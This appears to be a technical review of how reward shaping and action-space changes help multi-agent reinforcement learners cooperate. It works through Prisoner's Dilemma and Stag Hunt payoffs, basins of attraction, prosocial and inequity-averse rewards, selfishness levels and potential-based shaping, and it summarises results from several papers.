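# Reward shaping and action-space changes as ways to get multi-agent learners to cooperate

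## How learning agents fail to cooperate, and what a designer can change

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to earn more reward for itself. Examples include programs that route cars through a road network and, more recently, language models that negotiate with one another. Such agents often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. The designer, meaning whoever trains the agents or runs the environment, can change what earns reward or what the agents are able to do. Which change helps depends on why cooperation failed. The two common causes produce the same visible symptoms, poor rewards and agents that have stopped improving.

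A reward is a number that an agent receives after each step. An agent's action space is the set of actions open to it, and its policy sets the probability of each action given what the agent observes. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward. The usual model of the shared environment is the Markov game, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) treats as the common framework for the whole field. At each step of a Markov game, all the agents act at once, and the current state and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A Markov game with only one state and one round is a table of payoffs, and two such tables are enough to show both failures.

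A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Learners whose policies have stopped changing are usually at or near an equilibrium, since anywhere else at least one of them could still gain by changing. But an equilibrium need not maximize welfare, the sum of all the agents' rewards, and this is the problem that reward shaping and action-space changes try to address. In *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle (2024) describes it with two terms from transport planning. In the "user equilibrium", every driver takes whichever road is fastest for that driver, while in the "social optimum", total travel time is as small as it can be. Total travel time can be much higher in the user equilibrium than in the social optimum.

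### The Prisoner's Dilemma: there is no cooperative equilibrium to find

In each cell below, the first number is the reward of the agent choosing the row and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns −p − 3(1 − p) = 2p − 3 on average, and defecting earns −2(1 − p) = 2p − 2. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, so an agent can choose it without predicting what its partner will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and its welfare of −4 is the lowest in the table (mutual cooperation gives −2, and one-sided defection −3).

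Better learning, whether from a larger network, more experience or smarter exploration, will make the agents find defection sooner and hold on to it more firmly, because defecting earns each of them more reward. Understanding the situation does not help. Oesterle points out that an agent can know that everyone loses when cooperation breaks down and still do better by defecting. Agents can cooperate only if they can punish a defector in later games or make an enforceable agreement, and neither is possible in the one-off game.

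### The Stag Hunt: a good equilibrium that learners rarely reach

Two agents decide separately whether to hunt a stag together or forage for mushrooms. The payoffs come from *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021).

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | −6, 1 |
| Forage | 1, −6 | 1, 1 |

Hunting together is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to foraging reduces its payoff from 2 to 1. Foraging together is also an equilibrium because a forager who switches to hunting alone reduces its payoff from 1 to −6. Every agent prefers the hunting equilibrium, a property called payoff dominance. The agents have no conflict of interest, so one might expect them to learn to hunt together.

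The two learners usually fail to learn to hunt together. Hunting earns 2 if the partner also hunts and −6 if the partner doesn't, while foraging always earns 1. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting earns 8q − 6 on average, so it beats foraging only when q is above 7/8. Two new learners that choose at random each average −2 from hunting and 1 from foraging, so each starts to hunt a little less. That lowers the other's average return from hunting, and both end up foraging.

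An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting behaviours from which learning ends at that equilibrium. Its size can be worked out by hand for a very simple learner, such as one that shifts its hunting probability in proportion to the current advantage of hunting over foraging, 8q − 7, where q is the other agent's hunting probability. When both agents learn this way, the gap between their probabilities shrinks over time, while the sum rises if it starts above 7/4 and falls if it starts below. The pair therefore ends up hunting exactly when the two starting probabilities add up to more than 7/4, which is true of 1/32 of all possible starting pairs, about 3%.

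Risk dominance is a quick way to guess which equilibrium has the larger basin. Each equilibrium's score is the product of what the two players would each lose by deviating from it alone. Hunting scores 1 × 1 = 1 and foraging scores 7 × 7 = 49, so foraging risk-dominates. The score depends only on these losses, not on how good the equilibrium is for the players.

Wang and colleagues tested how well this holds for real learners. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks (neural networks that learn to estimate the value of each action) from 1,024 random starts per game, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. The probabilities in the third column of the table follow from the payoffs. In Assurance, a milder variant of the Stag Hunt, both agents get 0 whenever they choose different actions.

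| Game | Reward for hunting alone | Hunting pays if partner hunts with probability above | Runs that reached the better equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 0 | 1/3 | 56.8% |
| Stag Hunt, low risk | −2 | 3/4 | 25.4% |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | −6 | 7/8 | 8.6% |
| Stag Hunt, high risk | −10 | 11/12 | 0.0% |

The reward for success is 2 in every row. Only the penalty for failing to match changes, and that alone lowers the success rate from more than half to zero. The success rate also falls as players are added. With the medium-risk payoffs, 7.8% of three-player runs and 5.1% of four-player runs ended in hunting.

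Learners other than deep Q-networks can also select the risk-dominant equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the standard failures of noisy independent learning. In the simulations of *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), a simple automaton that occasionally acts at random was also at the risk-dominant outcome most of the time in the long run.

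Foraging can be a reasonable choice. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 for hunting together, 0 for hunting alone and 2 for foraging, the safe option. Hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts with probability above one half, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates and the agents' attitude to risk could decide which one they reach. Less risk-averse agents found the stag equilibrium and got team returns near 60, while strongly risk-averse ones settled for about 20. But when the experimenters added noise to a partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply and the cautious agents' returns barely changed. A designer who moves agents to the stag equilibrium therefore improves their welfare but makes them somewhat more vulnerable to unpredictable partners.

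### Two failures, two kinds of remedy

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma in the strict sense because each agent gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and the designer has to change the game to make it one. The change must be permanent, because if a bonus for cooperating lapses, defection is again better by 1 and the agents will relearn it.

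The Stag Hunt already has the equilibrium that everyone wants, but learning agents can fail to reach it, which is a coordination failure. The designer's help can be temporary, because once the agents are in that equilibrium's basin of attraction, their own rewards are enough to keep them cooperating.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested whether a temporary correction to learning can produce lasting cooperation in a Stag Hunt. Under ordinary policy-gradient learning, in which each agent nudges its policy toward higher reward, 27% of the starting points on a grid led to cooperation. The researchers then added a correction that makes each agent account for how its present behaviour will affect its partner's next updates. This raised the share to 42.6%, with the gains clustered just outside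 the original cooperative region, where a small push is enough. A permanent correction moves the point where learning settles slightly away from the original equilibrium, so they also tried fading it out. In 80 runs, 42.5% ended in cooperation with the fading and 41.25% without it, which is no real difference, so the gain lasted after the correction was removed.

That is decent support for the diagnosis in a small game where every basin can be drawn. The evidence is much weaker for neural networks. When the same researchers removed the correction at a preset time in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, none of 25 runs succeeded, apparently because the agents had not yet reached a good basin. The correction has to last until they do, and in a large environment a designer can't see where that basin begins.

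Much of the literature uses "social dilemma" more broadly. Du and colleagues give the standard conditions, which require mutual cooperation to beat the alternatives and at least one of two temptations, greed or fear, to be present. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and fear means that mutual defection yields a higher payoff than being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, but the Stag Hunt qualifies with fear alone. A paper that reports success "in social dilemmas" may therefore have solved nothing harder than a coordination failure, so it is worth checking the payoffs before borrowing the method.

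### A test: start the learners at cooperation

Most real environments do not come with a payoff table, but a designer can still find out why learners fail to cooperate by starting them with cooperative policies. These can be obtained, for instance, by first training the agents on the group's total reward. Each agent then continues learning from its own original reward. If the agents keep cooperating, cooperation is an equilibrium and the problem is reaching it. If they drift away, those policies are not an equilibrium, and a better starting point will not make them last.

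A variant that takes less computation needs no further learning. Du and colleagues describe how researchers take a set of policies that cooperate and a set that defect, play them against each other in every pairing, and average the returns. This gives an empirical payoff table for a game that may have thousands of states, and greed and fear can be read directly from it. The method is limited because the table covers only the policies the researchers chose to include.

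Exploration can spoil the test. Many learners explore by acting at random on a fraction ε of steps, so with two actions, a committed hunter still forages by accident on ε/2 of its steps. In the Stag Hunt above, hunting stays worthwhile only if the partner forages less than 1/8 of the time, which requires ε below 1/4. Wang and colleagues started their training at 0.3. Two committed hunters restarted at that rate would average 0.8 from hunting and 1 from foraging, and could abandon a sound equilibrium before exploration faded. The test should run with exploration reduced to roughly the level expected in deployment.

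Language models can start out fairly cooperative because of habits picked up earlier, then lose that cooperation when each is trained on its own reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several open families on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B so that the models would not simply recall the game. All of them started out earning more than greedy play would, but drifted down to the greedy level under ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent pursuing its own reward.

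The repeated game can have a cooperative equilibrium, because agents that meet again and remember what happened can punish defection. Under the policy known as grim trigger, an agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Let γ, the discount factor, be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. With the payoffs above, endless cooperation is worth −1/(1 − γ). A single defection earns 0 now and −2 in every later round, which is worth −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more. Garrido-Merchán's monograph does the same calculation with different payoffs and reaches the same threshold. It also points out that agents without memory can sustain only the one-shot equilibrium, while a single bit of memory is enough to support cooperation. Two teams could therefore run the same algorithm on the same dilemma and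 report opposite results because only one gave its agents memory.

So repetition turns a social dilemma into something closer to a Stag Hunt, with a good and a bad equilibrium, each with its own basin of attraction. The good basin can be small. Shcherbinin and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves, for one family of learners and an intermediate range of discount factors, that the basin of grim trigger covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting configurations, whatever the learning rate. This range is wide enough that the details of learning could often decide the outcome.

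The test's "start at cooperation" therefore has to include how agents respond to defection. Agents that cooperate unconditionally will fail in the repeated game, as they do in the one-shot game, because each can profit by exploiting the other, but agents that also retaliate may pass. Piche and colleagues found evidence for this when they used a modified training method to produce agents that reciprocate, then froze one and trained a new, self-interested learner against it. The new learner could not exploit its partner and learned to cooperate. The drift in their ordinary runs therefore reflects a fault in the models' starting policies and is little evidence about the game. A designer who sees such drift should try a retaliating policy before deciding that the rewards or actions have to change.

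### Where a designer can step in

Oesterle lists four parts of a Markov game that an outside party can change: what the agents observe, what reward they receive, which actions they can take, and how the environment moves from one state to the next. Oesterle considers changes to observations and transitions somewhat artificial and rare in practice, which leaves rewards and actions. A designer can also change the learning algorithm, as Shcherbinin's group did, but this is separate from the four interventions and works only on agents whose training the designer controls.

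There is no sharp line between changing rewards and changing actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any fine above 1 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. As the fine grows without limit, defection becomes an action that no competent agent would take, which is nearly the same as deleting it from the environment. The two approaches still differ during learning, because an agent has to defect, probably many times, before it learns how much the fine reduces its reward, whereas it cannot try an action that does not exist.

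Gifting is also hard to classify as a change to the actions or to the rewards, because it adds an action that only moves reward from the giver to another agent. In their survey, Du and colleagues classify it both ways. They describe gifting in the text as a "game extension" that works through an expanded action space, but their summary table lists it with the methods that give agents a concern for others' rewards.

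What separates the methods in practice is who decides, on each occasion, whether reward moves. The terms below follow that criterion.

| Intervention | What the designer changes | Who decides whether reward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward shaping | The reward that an agent learns from | The designer |
| Gift action | Adds an action that gives reward to other agents | The giver, every time |
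| Contract | Adds actions for entering an agreement that binds agents to transfer reward under stated conditions | The agents, when they agree |
| Mediator | Adds an action that hands an agent's choice of move to a third party | No transfer is needed |
| Restriction | Removes actions, with the environment enforcing the rule | Nobody; rewards stay as they are |

By this criterion, a fine imposed by the designer is explicit reward shaping, however large it is, and a ban is a restriction. Gifts and contracts count as changes to the action space, even though they transfer reward. In a game with two actions, restrictions are the crudest tool on the list, since removing one action dictates the other. They can be subtler in larger games; for example, closing a road sometimes speeds up traffic for everyone.

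"Reward shaping" also has an older, narrower meaning. *ARMS* (2026) defines it for several agents as adding a term to each agent's reward or replacing the reward altogether, mainly to speed up learning, though the policy may also change. Researchers who want faster learning without changing the policy use potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a score and adds the discounted difference in score between one state and the next to the reward. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this preserves the equilibria of a Markov game, as *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) recounts. In a social dilemma where cooperation is not already an equilibrium, potential-based shaping therefore cannot make it one. Explicit reward shaping, as this report uses the term, is meant to change incentives. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)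 warns that arbitrary shaping of individual agents' rewards may encourage free-riding or lock in bad conventions.

In this report, welfare always means the sum of the agents' rewards before any shaping. Otherwise a designer could raise welfare by handing out bonuses while the agents kept defecting.

### The 2021 argument for leaving agents selfish

The case for treating reward shaping and action-space changes as rivals comes largely from Wang and colleagues. Earlier researchers had tackled the Stag Hunt by changing each agent's reward to include its partners' rewards. Wang's group objected that this rests on a strong assumption, that someone outside can change every agent's reward so that it cares about the others. Gifting avoids that assumption because the agents stay selfish and each decides for itself, without a supervisor, whether to use the new gifting action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge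 that gifting works only where the designer can extend the agents' action space.

Both halves of the argument concern what the designer has access to, not which method works better. The strength of the objection depends on who owns the agents. A laboratory that trains every agent itself already writes the reward function, so the "strong assumption" holds. If the agents belong to competing firms, no single party can rewrite all their rewards, but whoever runs the shared platform may well control the list of permitted actions. Oesterle adds that shaping agents the designer doesn't know also requires them to respond to a given amount of reward in roughly the same way, and requires the designer to have enough reward or punishment to keep going until behaviour changes. Restrictions require neither, though someone must be able to enforce them.

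The argument is also limited to coordination failure. The same paper proves that gifts which only move reward between agents add no new pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) to a one-shot game. This doesn't matter in the Stag Hunt, where hunting together is already an equilibrium. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, mutual defection remains the only pure equilibrium, so a designer has to use explicit shaping, a binding contract or a restriction.

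## Changing the rewards

The most direct way to shape rewards is to add part of the partner's reward to each agent's own. Agent 1 then learns from r₁ + w·r₂ instead of r₁, where the designer chooses the weight w. With w = 0 the agent is selfish, and with w = 1 it learns from the pair's total reward. Many other methods are variations on this sum. Sharing rewards works very differently in a social dilemma than in a coordination failure, as the two games above show.

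### A weight on the partner's reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gains its partner 2, whatever the partner does. With weight w on the partner's reward, the agent's shaped reward therefore changes by 2w − 1. When w is above 1/2, cooperation is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Below 1/2, defection stays dominant, so a designer who raises w in small steps may see no improvement and stop just short of the threshold.

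In the Stag Hunt, if the partner hunts with probability q, hunting earns an expected 8(1 + w)q − 7 more shaped reward than foraging. Hunting is therefore the better choice once q exceeds 7/(8(1 + w)), a threshold that falls gradually as w increases.

| Weight w | Prisoner's Dilemma: change in shaped reward from cooperating | Stag Hunt: hunting pays if partner hunts with probability above |
|---|---|---|
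| 0 | −1 | 7/8 |
| 1/4 | −1/2 | 7/10 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 7/12 |
| 1 | +1 | 7/16 |

When both agents learn from the summed reward, the required probability falls from 7/8 to 7/16, so two new learners that choose at random now tend toward hunting. For the simple learner of the previous section, the share of starting pairs that end in hunting rises from about 3% to about 62%. Foraging together is still an equilibrium, however much weight each agent gives its partner's reward. An agent that switches to hunting alone loses 7, while its foraging partner gets 1 either way, so weighting the partner's reward doesn't make it worthwhile to switch first.

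Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, expressed the same idea as (1 − α)·r₁ + α·r₂ and called α the agent's prosociality. An α of 1/2 corresponds to w = 1, and the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is α = 1/3. They proved that in any two-player Stag Hunt, the basin of the hunting equilibrium grows with either agent's α, and that at some level of α, hunting becomes the only stable outcome. In the Stag Hunt above, that level is α = 1, where the agent ignores its own reward. A lower level is enough in variants where a forager earns more when its partner hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly advise against going above 1/2, because an agent that values its partner's reward more than its own may learn a policy that is bad for both.

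### Changing only one agent

Their more useful result is that one prosocial agent can be enough. If only one of the two simple learners in the Stag Hunt gets the summed reward, hunting pays off for that agent once its partner hunts with probability above 7/16, while the selfish agent's threshold is still 7/8. The prosocial agent starts hunting earlier, which raises its partner's return from hunting. About 30% of starting pairs now end in hunting, which is ten times the share for two selfish agents but well short of the 62% for two prosocial ones. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's own runs, which used policy-gradient learners and the same payoffs except for a varying penalty for hunting alone, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two.

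The result weakens as the group grows. In one experiment, five agents on a network each chose one action and played the Stag Hunt with all their neighbours. On a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a second experiment, a "weak-link" game, five agents each chose an effort from 0 to 5. Effort reduced an agent's own reward, and every agent received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in this game. Extra effort helps the others only if the agent making it was the only one at the lowest level, so a prosocial agent usually has no more reason to raise its effort first than the lone hunter has to hunt.

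In larger games, learning also depends on what agents find while exploring. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained image-reading networks on games played on 5 × 5 grids. In one game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or let it mature, after which picking it gave both agents 2. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents moving at random sometimes reach a mature plant and a partner that waits is easy to learn from. It helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chased the nearest agent and usually gored it before the other arrived. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it. Two agents moving at random rarely land on it together, and weighting the partner's reward cannot reinforce an outcome that the agents never experience.

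### Penalising inequality

A designer can also penalise differences in reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took this from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For two agents, agent 1 learns from

r₁ − a·max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − b·max(r₁ − r₂, 0),

where a is the penalty for being behind and b the penalty for being ahead. With more agents, the formula averages the differences over all the others.

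In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator now earns −3b instead of 0, while cooperating with one earns −1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once b is above 1/3. But against a defector, cooperating earns −3 − 3a and defecting earns −2, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The penalty turns the social dilemma into a coordination problem, which the agents may still fail to solve. With a = 0 and b = 1/2, cooperating has the higher expected reward only if the partner cooperates with probability above 2/3. Raising a to 1 increases that threshold to 8/9.

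With these numbers, the penalty for being behind only does harm, but it becomes useful when agents can punish each other. As Willis, Du and colleagues explain in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), when a selfish agent's gains leave the others below average, the penalty motivates them to punish the selfish agent.

In longer games agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing a single step is misleading: an agent that has just eaten an apple may still be the poorest of the group. Hughes and colleagues compared rewards accumulated up to the present. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared future returns instead, and combined fairness with a weight on the other agent's return. For positive returns R₁ and R₂, agent 1 learns from

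(α·R₁^ρ + (1 − α)·R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on the agent's *own* return. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. With α = 1/2, for example, returns of 4 and 0 are worth as much as 2 and 2 when ρ = 1, but half as much when ρ = 1/2.

They tested the formula in Cleanup, a grid game in which agents earn 1 for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns nothing. In the harder version, two agents had a cleaning tool that failed half the time, and the researchers ran training ten times for each reward.

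| Each agent learned from | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Welfare per step | Equality of reward (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| The average reward of both | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Altruism combined with fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The agents in the second row, which learn from the average reward, already try to maximise welfare, yet they achieved about 42% less of it than the agents with the combined formula. Their incentives were right, so the shortfall must have come from the learning process.

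The advantage was smaller in the easier condition where the cleaning tool always worked, with both agents cleaning in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for inequity aversion. Wei and colleagues also compared the rewards in Harvest, where agents that eat apples too fast stop them regrowing. Welfare per step was 0.72 with the combined formula, 0.58 with the average reward, 0.49 with selfish agents and 0.43 with inequity aversion, but this comparison used a single random seed. They tuned both coefficients for each game and settled on α = 0.3, so each agent weighted its partner's return more than twice as heavily as its own. In Cleanup, equality collapsed when α was much lower. A new environment would probably require tuning both values again.

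### How much is enough

In a game with known payoffs, a designer can calculate the smallest sufficient change. Willis and colleagues have each of n agents keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others, so that agent i receives

s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

They define a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which cooperation is still dominant. The level is 3/4 in their Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where it gives the partner only 2. Unlike adding a weight to the partner's reward, this sharing leaves the total reward unchanged, because one agent gives up whatever another receives.

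A second measure, the selfishness level, adds a multiple of the group's welfare to each agent's reward. It is the smallest multiple at which some outcome with the highest welfare becomes an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a cooperator with a cooperating partner gets −1 − 2α and a defector gets −3α, so the selfishness level is 1. (This α multiplies welfare and isn't the prosociality α.) All these notations describe the same threshold:

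| Notation | What each agent learns from | Threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma above |
|---|---|---|
| Added weight w | r₁ + w·r₂ | w = 1/2 |
| Prosociality α | (1 − α)·r₁ + α·r₂ | α = 1/3 |
| Share kept s | s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂ | s = 2/3 |
| Selfishness level α | r₁ + α·(r₁ + r₂) | α = 1 |

At the threshold an agent is indifferent, so the designer has to go slightly past it. The two measures agree partly because of the game chosen here, since one requires cooperation to be dominant and the other requires it only to be an equilibrium. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, show that applying exactly the selfishness level can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. If the lone cooperator's payoff is 0, this happens whenever the payoff for mutual defection is greater than the extra payoff an agent gets by exploiting a cooperator.

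The selfishness level of the Stag Hunt is 0, because hunting together is already an equilibrium without any change of incentives. Yet Wang and colleagues' learners reached it in only 8.6% of runs at these payoffs, so agents may fail to learn to cooperate even when the selfishness level is 0. The self-interest level doesn't apply here, because Willis and colleagues define it only for games in which cooperating always raises welfare. In the Stag Hunt above, one agent that switches to hunting the stag alone lowers the total from 2 to −5, and no amount of reward sharing makes that switch attractive.

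Agents in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. In the three-player version of Willis and colleagues' game, a cooperator's gift of 3 is split between the two other players, and each agent can keep 3/5 of its own reward. By the same calculation, each of ten players could keep 1/4. Agents can share less if the designer knows who affects whom and can target the sharing. When each of the three players benefits only the next one in a circle, each can keep 3/4, provided it gives the remaining quarter to the one agent whose behaviour affects it.

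Equal sharing also fails when the best outcome requires agents to play different roles. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which welfare is highest if exactly two agents cooperate. Equal sharing makes all three such outcomes equilibria but doesn't determine which agent defects. Unequal shares can determine the defector in advance, but each agent then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

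This arithmetic is hard to apply to a game with thousands of states. Roesch and colleagues propose using the highest selfishness level found in any state where the agents face a dilemma, but this was too complex to calculate for Cleanup and Harvest. They instead set the multiple by hand, and a value of 100 noticeably improved welfare over five runs. At that value, each agent weights the others' rewards at 100/101 of its own, which is nearly the same as sharing a reward. The experiment does not show the smallest multiple that would work.

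### Letting the agents adjust the mixture

Agents can also learn the shares during training. In Gemp, McKee and colleagues' *D3C* (2022), each agent controls a row of weights that divides its own reward among all the agents. The weights in a row sum to 1, so the total reward never changes. Every agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward. Periodically, it alters its weights slightly and trains with the altered mixture for a while. If its return falls, it moves its weights in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone. The method aims to reduce the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost.

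On a small road network where selfish drivers took 80 minutes and the best arrangement took 65, drivers using D3C ended up near the best arrangement. The method also came close to full cooperation in Coins, in which an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's. The gain and loss are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. In one run of Coins, however, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to keeping more of their own reward and taking each other's coins, and then cooperated again.

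Willis and colleagues object that D3C balances welfare against the size of the transfers and so may not reach the best outcome. This criticism of the guarantee seems right, though Gemp and colleagues switched off the penalty on transfers in all but one of their main experiments. A designer who needs a known level of cooperation should calculate the shares where possible and otherwise treat D3C as a search method.

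### Potential-based shaping: a different starting point, the same equilibria

All the recipes so far change what is in an agent's interest. Potential-based shaping leaves that alone. If Φ(s) is the score, or potential, that the designer gives state s, the extra reward for a move from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The proof that this preserves the equilibria, which Devlin and Kudenko gave in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), is a cancellation and holds however many agents receive the extra reward.

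Add up the extra rewards over time, discounting step t by γᵗ. Each state after the first contributes its potential twice, once as the state the agent enters and once as the state it leaves, with opposite signs and the same discount. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, where s₀ is the starting state. An agent's policy can't affect where it starts, so the shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and whatever was a best response before is still one. (If episodes end, the potential of the final state survives too, so a designer should set it to zero.)

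Potential-based shaping can change which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that this shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with value estimates raised by Φ(s) in each state. It therefore changes what the agent tries first, which changes what the other learners experience.

They demonstrated this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Over 100 repetitions, agents without shaping learned the best outcome 72% of the time. Potentials that favored that outcome raised this to 100%, and potentials that favored the mismatch lowered it to 0%. The agents guided toward the mismatch settled on the safe branch and never on the mismatch, because it wasn't an equilibrium. But when the researchers gave a plain bonus for entering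 the mismatch state, without the subtraction, the agents learned to mismatch and received −10.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma shows why potential-based shaping cannot resolve a true social dilemma. Both actions start from the same state and end the game, so both receive the same extra reward and defecting is still better by 1. Shaping can't help in the one-shot Stag Hunt for the same reason. It needs a game with intermediate states that separate the good path from the bad one. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game if the state records past moves, but cooperation can already be an equilibrium there. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes and Littman in which one shaped agent led an unshaped one to a better joint policy.

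This limitation is also the method's main attraction. If the designer has diagnosed a coordination failure and then chooses a bad potential, learning can slow down or settle on a poor equilibrium, but the potential can't create new equilibria.

### Blurred credit and idle agents

Shared rewards make it harder for an agent to tell what its own actions achieved. Du and colleagues point out that if one agent helps while another gets in the way, agents can't tell from a single team reward which of them deserves the credit. The problem grows with the number of agents. If the rewards of n agents fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, their sum has n times the variance of a single reward, while the effect of one agent's action may be no larger than it was on that agent's own reward. In that case, the agent needs roughly n times as much experience to detect the effect.

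One sign is slow learning. Another is a respectable team score despite very uneven work. An agent can keep doing little indefinitely because it gets the same reward whether or not it contributes. Wei and colleagues found the unevenness by counting each agent's cleaning actions. In all ten of their runs with the average reward, only one of the two agents cleaned.

An uneven division of work can still be good for the group. Gemp and colleagues trained five agents on total reward in a larger Cleanup game, and two always cleaned while three ate. The researchers used this result as their benchmark for the best achievable welfare, although agents trained with D3C took turns and all earned something. To find out whether an agent that seems inactive is idle or specialised, a designer can replace it with one that does nothing and see whether welfare falls.

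Assigning credit for rewards is hardest early in training, when every agent still acts almost at random, so the weight on other agents' rewards can start low and rise later. OpenAI Five, a team of five networks trained to play the video game Dota 2, had a "team spirit" setting that its developers raised from 0.3 to 1 during training. By the formula that Gemp and colleagues give, each network at first kept 76% of its own reward and received 6% of each teammate's. By the end, it received 20% of every network's reward, including its own. The agents could therefore learn basic skills from a fairly clear signal before they had to learn teamwork.

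### Exploitation by a selfish newcomer

An agent with w above 1/2 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever its partner does. If a selfish agent joins, the shaped agent gets −3 in every round and the selfish agent gets 0. More training does not help, because the shaped agent has already learned the behavior that maximizes its shaped reward. At w = 1, that reward is −3 when it is exploited and −4 when it defects in return.

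An inequality penalty avoids this. Against a defector, the inequity-averse agent gets −2 from defecting and −3 − 3a from cooperating, so it defects too. In the one-shot game, however, the penalty leaves the bad equilibrium in place, while a weight on others' reward removes it but leaves the agents open to exploitation. The weight is the better choice if the agents will only ever meet each other. If strangers may join, neither method is satisfactory alone, and the agents need to reciprocate, which is only possible if they meet repeatedly.

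When every agent in training has the same reward shaping, the training curves don't show whether a selfish agent could exploit the shaped ones. To test this, the designer has to add a learner with its original, selfish reward and record both sides' returns. The partner also matters in Peysakhovich and Lerer's advice to use prosocial agents in Stag Hunts. A prosocial agent benefits only if its partner is still learning, and it would do better to be selfish with a partner that will never hunt stag.

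### Learned shaping terms and misleading scores

Agents can learn the extra reward, or shaping term, themselves. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each of three agents a small network that learned a shaping term from what that agent could observe. The agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. They averaged −24.20, no better than independent agents with a fixed, hand-written shaping term, which averaged −23.19. A third group, which had the fixed term and a shared critic, averaged +1.92. The critic is a network that receives information about the whole environment during training and estimates how well the agents are doing. Akella concludes that coordination of this kind requires centralised training.

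The scores don't match how many landmarks the agents covered. The group with the top score covered an average of 0.27 of the three landmarks, compared with 0.89 for the agents with learned shaping and 0.96 for the independent ones. The original reward in this task subtracts distances and collision penalties, so it can never be above zero, and an average of +1.92 has to include shaping bonuses. The 26-point gap is therefore poor evidence for centralised training. The finding that learned shaping brought no gain over fixed shaping is safer, but it rests on one task and three random seeds. The task was also fully cooperative, so it doesn't test whether learned shaping can resolve a social dilemma.

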